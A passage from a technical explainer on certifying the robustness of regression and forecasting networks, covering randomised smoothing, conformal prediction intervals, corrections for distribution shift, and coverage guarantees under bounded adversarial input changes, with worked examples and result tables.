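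### Taking the median over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs on copies of the input with added Gaussian noise, so it doesn't need access to the weights. For regression, *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed taking the median of these outputs.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each input value and the attacker can move the input by 0.25. The attacked median must then lie between the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles of the outputs on noisy copies of the clean input. The proof follows the share of outputs that are at most some threshold t:

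1. Let p be this share on the clean input. Moving the input by a distance d also moves the centre of the noise by d.
2. For a given p, the share falls most when a flat boundary separates the copies with outputs up to t from the rest, and the attack moves the centre straight towards the other side. The problem then has only one dimension.
3. If the noise has standard deviation τ, the share after the attack is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/τ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.
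4. Here d/τ is 0.5. If t is the 69.1st percentile, then Φ⁻¹(0.691) is 0.5, and the share after the attack is at least Φ(0), or one half.

At least half the outputs are therefore still at or below t, so the median under attack cannot be higher than t. The same argument in the other direction gives the 30.9th percentile as the lower bound. If the variances on the noisy copies have a 30.9th percentile of 3 and a 69.1st percentile of 5.5, no allowed attack can move the median variance below 3 or above 5.5.

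The average is harder to bound than the median, because a few extreme outputs can change it a lot. Suppose an output can lie between 0 and 100 and averages 50 over the noisy copies. With the same noise and attack, the standard bound on the average runs from 30.9 to 69.1, even if nearly all the outputs are close to 50. If the outputs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the bound on the median runs only from 49.5 to 50.5.

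Chiang and colleagues applied smoothing to YOLOv3, an object detector, using 2,000 noisy copies of each photograph, so each prediction took about 2,000 times as much computation. They counted a box as certifiably correct if it would still overlap the true box well enough after any allowed attack. YOLOv3 scored 49% on a standard measure for detectors without smoothing and 32% with it, but the guaranteed score under attack was about 4%. An actual attack reduced the share of objects found by 1.1%, so they concluded that the bound was probably loose. However, the attack took only 20 steps, and a stronger one might have done more damage.

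Zhang and Frank return to the average but replace the fixed output range with C, the variance of the outputs over the noisy copies (not the variance the network predicts). They prove that the smoothed output changes by less than a tolerance h for every attack shorter than

R = τ · √ln(1 + h²/C).

For the log-variance with τ = 0.5, h = 1 and C = 1, this gives a safe distance of 0.42. If the smoothed log-variance is also known to have zero gradient at that input, the more detailed formula increases the distance to 0.54. In tests on predicting the rotation angle of handwritten digits, using the gradient gave much stronger certificates than the best previous method. In practice, C and the gradient are estimated from random samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

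### Smoothing a whole forecast

Yoon and colleagues extended smoothing to forecasters that output a distribution. Their method repeatedly adds noise to the past values and draws one possible future from the forecaster each time. These futures form the smoothed forecast.

For small attacks, their theorem limits the average change in the forecast's quantiles, and so limits how much both its centre and its width can change. If the smoothed forecast for some hour is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 20/0.5, or 40 per unit of attack length. An attack of length 0.05 can then move the quantiles by at most about 2 on average. If the attacked forecast is also Gaussian, its standard deviation must stay between about 17.5 and 22.5.

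The simplest way to meet the theorem's conditions is to limit the mean and variance that the original forecaster can output. An exponential variance output has no upper limit unless the designer adds one.

The tests on DeepAR compared smoothing with adding noise to the training data. The table gives the error of the final forecast step as a percentage of the true values, first without an attack and then with an attack of size 1.0, which is enough to change each of 100 past values by 10%.

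| Data | Ordinary | Smoothed | Trained with noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 3.6 / 21.0 | 4.3 / 19.2 | 2.2 / 11.7 | 2.3 / 9.9 |
| Daily series from a forecasting contest | 6.2 / 37.6 | 6.5 / 32.7 | 5.6 / 21.9 | 5.5 / 19.4 |
| Road traffic | 18.3 / 43.5 | 22.9 / 38.9 | 17.9 / 37.8 | 21.3 / 34.8 |
| Electricity use | 9.3 / 40.3 | 9.3 / 40.1 | 8.6 / 30.6 | 8.6 / 30.7 |

Smoothing alone helped a little on three datasets and not at all on electricity use. Training with noise helped more, although it provides no certificate by itself and was not reliable against larger attacks. At an attack size of 1.4, the noise-trained forecaster had an error of 49% on the daily series, compared with 44% for the ordinary one. These figures do not show whether smoothing preserved the intervals' coverage.

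### How conformal prediction guarantees coverage

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to decide how wide the intervals should be. For a variance network and a target of 90% coverage, the procedure is:

1. Set aside K examples that played no part in training, called the calibration data.
2. Give each one a score, |y − μ(x)|/σ(x), which is its error in predicted standard deviations.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let q be the one at position 0.9 × (K + 1), rounded up.
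4. For a new input, output the interval μ(x) ± q·σ(x).

With 99 calibration examples, q is the 90th smallest score. Examples are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from the same distribution. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q, in which case the interval contains the true value.

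The guarantee does not require the predicted variance to be accurate. If every predicted standard deviation were ten times too small, q would be ten times larger and the intervals would stay the same. But the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all inputs, so coverage can be much lower on the hard ones.

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible sets of calibration data. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested this with an ordinary classifier on ImageNet photographs. For classification, conformal prediction outputs a set of classes instead of an interval. With 1,000 calibration photographs, coverage averaged 90.1% over many random splits of the data, but only 55% of the splits gave coverage of at least 90%. The most efficient correction raised this share to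 90% and increased the average set size from 1.8 to 2.0 classes.

### Allowing for a limited shift

New data from a different source break exchangeability, as in the tests on heart volumes. Long and colleagues restore a guarantee by assuming a limit on how much the scores can change. They connect conformal prediction with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which optimises for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the observed data. Both methods compute a threshold like q from calibration scores, but conformal prediction raises it by choosing a higher-ranked score and DRO by adding a fixed amount.

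Their more general model of shift lets each score increase by up to η and a share ρ of the scores change by any amount. If a threshold covers a share c of the calibration distribution, the threshold plus η covers at least c − ρ of the shifted distribution. To guarantee 90% coverage, one can therefore choose a threshold that covers 90% + ρ of the calibration distribution and add η to it. Aiming for a still larger share protects against a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance.

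The researchers tested these corrections on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificially corrupted photographs. They calibrated on clean photographs with η = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02. The table shows the results for the mildest motion blur. The third column gives the share of calibration sets that led to at least 90% coverage.

| Method | Average coverage | Calibration sets reaching 90% | Median set size |
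|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 classes |
| Corrected for the shift | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 classes |
| Corrected for the shift and for unlucky calibration sets | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 classes |
| The same two corrections, using DRO | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 classes |

The DRO version returned all 1,000 classes in 34% of trials, because adding a fixed amount to a score that cannot exceed 1 can raise the threshold above every class's score. The result for the mildest corruption partly reflects tuning, since the researchers chose η and ρ so that the simplest correction would reach 90% coverage there. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell to 50%. The corrected methods also got worse as the corruption grew, because the limits no longer described the shift.

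In regression, maintaining coverage when conditions change can require wider intervals. Long and colleagues predicted where vehicles would be in six seconds by assuming constant speed and direction, without a neural network. They calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning vehicles. A 20-metre circle around the predicted position covered only 67% of the turning vehicles. Allowing each error to grow by 8 metres increased the circle's radius from 20 to 31 metres and raised coverage to 92%. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly affected the errors. The size of the correction therefore depends on how the errors change, which engineers may not know before they have labelled data from the new setting.

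### Allowing for an attack

An attack also breaks exchangeability, but the defender can assume a limit on how far it changes the input. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calls an interval or set robust if it keeps its coverage under every attack within that limit. Under this assumption, the original input lies within a known distance of the input received. An interval wide enough to contain the intervals for all inputs within that distance must contain the original input's interval, so it has at least the same coverage.

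For a variance network with Lipschitz constants M for the mean and L for the log-variance, one such interval is

μ(x′) ± (M·d + q·σ(x′)·e^(L·d/2)).

Suppose M is 1, L is 2, d is 0.5, q is 1.64 and the predicted standard deviation is 1. The interval then extends 3.2 on either side of the prediction instead of 1.64. This widening turns two stability bounds into a coverage guarantee, provided the clean data are exchangeable with the calibration data. An attacker can still make the interval less useful by raising the predicted standard deviation to 1.65, which would increase the half-width to almost 5.

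*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* applies the same idea to quantile regression, using a verifier instead of Lipschitz constants. One version runs the verifier on every new input and widens the interval to include every output an attack could have produced. The other uses the worst possible score for each calibration example to choose a larger constant correction, so new inputs need no verification. The table compares both versions with ordinary conformal intervals on the simulated tasks described earlier, under the largest attack. Each entry gives the coverage in percent, with the average interval width in brackets. The target coverage was 90%.

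| Simulated task | Ordinary | Verifier on new inputs | Verifier on calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal while avoiding an opponent | 74.5 (0.490) | 98.5 (0.855) | 96.6 (0.806) |
| Spread out over three landmarks | 76.8 (0.612) | 99.1 (0.992) | 97.7 (1.054) |
| Compete with an opponent for a landmark | 84.1 (0.652) | 96.1 (0.800) | 92.4 (0.795) |

The robust intervals were 22% to 74% wider. Their coverage was well above the 90% target, so they may have been wider than necessary, although a stronger attack than FGSM might have brought coverage closer to the target. The method also depends on the verifier. For large networks, exact verifiers take too long and faster ones give bounds too loose to be useful.

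Smoothing can also protect coverage. Gendler and colleagues proposed a smoothed version of conformal prediction for classifiers in 2021, but Yan and colleagues later found that its proof did not correctly account for the error from using a limited number of noisy copies. In the tests in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, the corrected version returned every possible class on all three image datasets. The verifier-based method returned an average of 4.5 of CIFAR-10's ten classes, compared with 1.7 for ordinary conformal prediction.

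*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy of each input instead of a large number. It bounds the probability of coverage directly, so the same proof applies to regression. With Gaussian noise, the rule for percentiles gives the size of the correction. If the attack is half as long as the noise's standard deviation, intervals with 90% coverage on noisy inputs could fall to 78%. To guarantee 90% under attack, the intervals need 96.3% coverage on noisy inputs. If the errors are Gaussian, this increase in coverage makes the intervals about 27% wider, and the noise may also reduce accuracy. The paper describes the guarantee as very conservative, because it uses no information about the inputs or their scores.

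### When the change is larger than the budget

Some guarantees weaken gradually as the actual change grows beyond the length the designer planned for. The table shows this for a planned length of 0.25 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first two guarantees concern the stability of the variance, and the third concerns coverage.

| Actual length of the change | Largest factor by which the variance can change, if L = 2 | Percentiles that bound the attacked median | Coverage guaranteed by smoothing, starting from 96.3% |
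|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.65 | 30.9 to 69.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 15.9 to 84.1 | 78% |
| 1 | 7.39 | 2.3 to 97.7 | 41% |

A verifier guarantees nothing about the output for inputs outside the region it checked, even those just outside it. For the two-part limit on shifted scores, the designer allows for some share of scores to increase by more than η. Each percentage point above that share lowers the guaranteed coverage by one percentage point. If the designer allowed for 2% and the true share is 10%, guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 82%. Actual coverage may be higher than either figure.

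Limits on changes to the input also do not protect against cases where the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change, as with the ageing air-quality sensor. A limit on the scores can cover such a change, but only if someone has estimated how much the errors will grow.

Inputs chosen by a search need a different correction because of the optimiser's curse. Suppose a program scores 10,000 candidates drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data and selects the one that looks best. Giving every candidate a 99.999% interval ensures at least a 90% chance that the selected interval contains the true value, because the chance that at least one interval misses is then at most 10%. Conformal prediction needs at least 99,999 calibration examples to produce finite intervals at that level. If the search creates candidates by following the network's gradients, they no longer come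 from the calibration distribution, and this guarantee does not apply.
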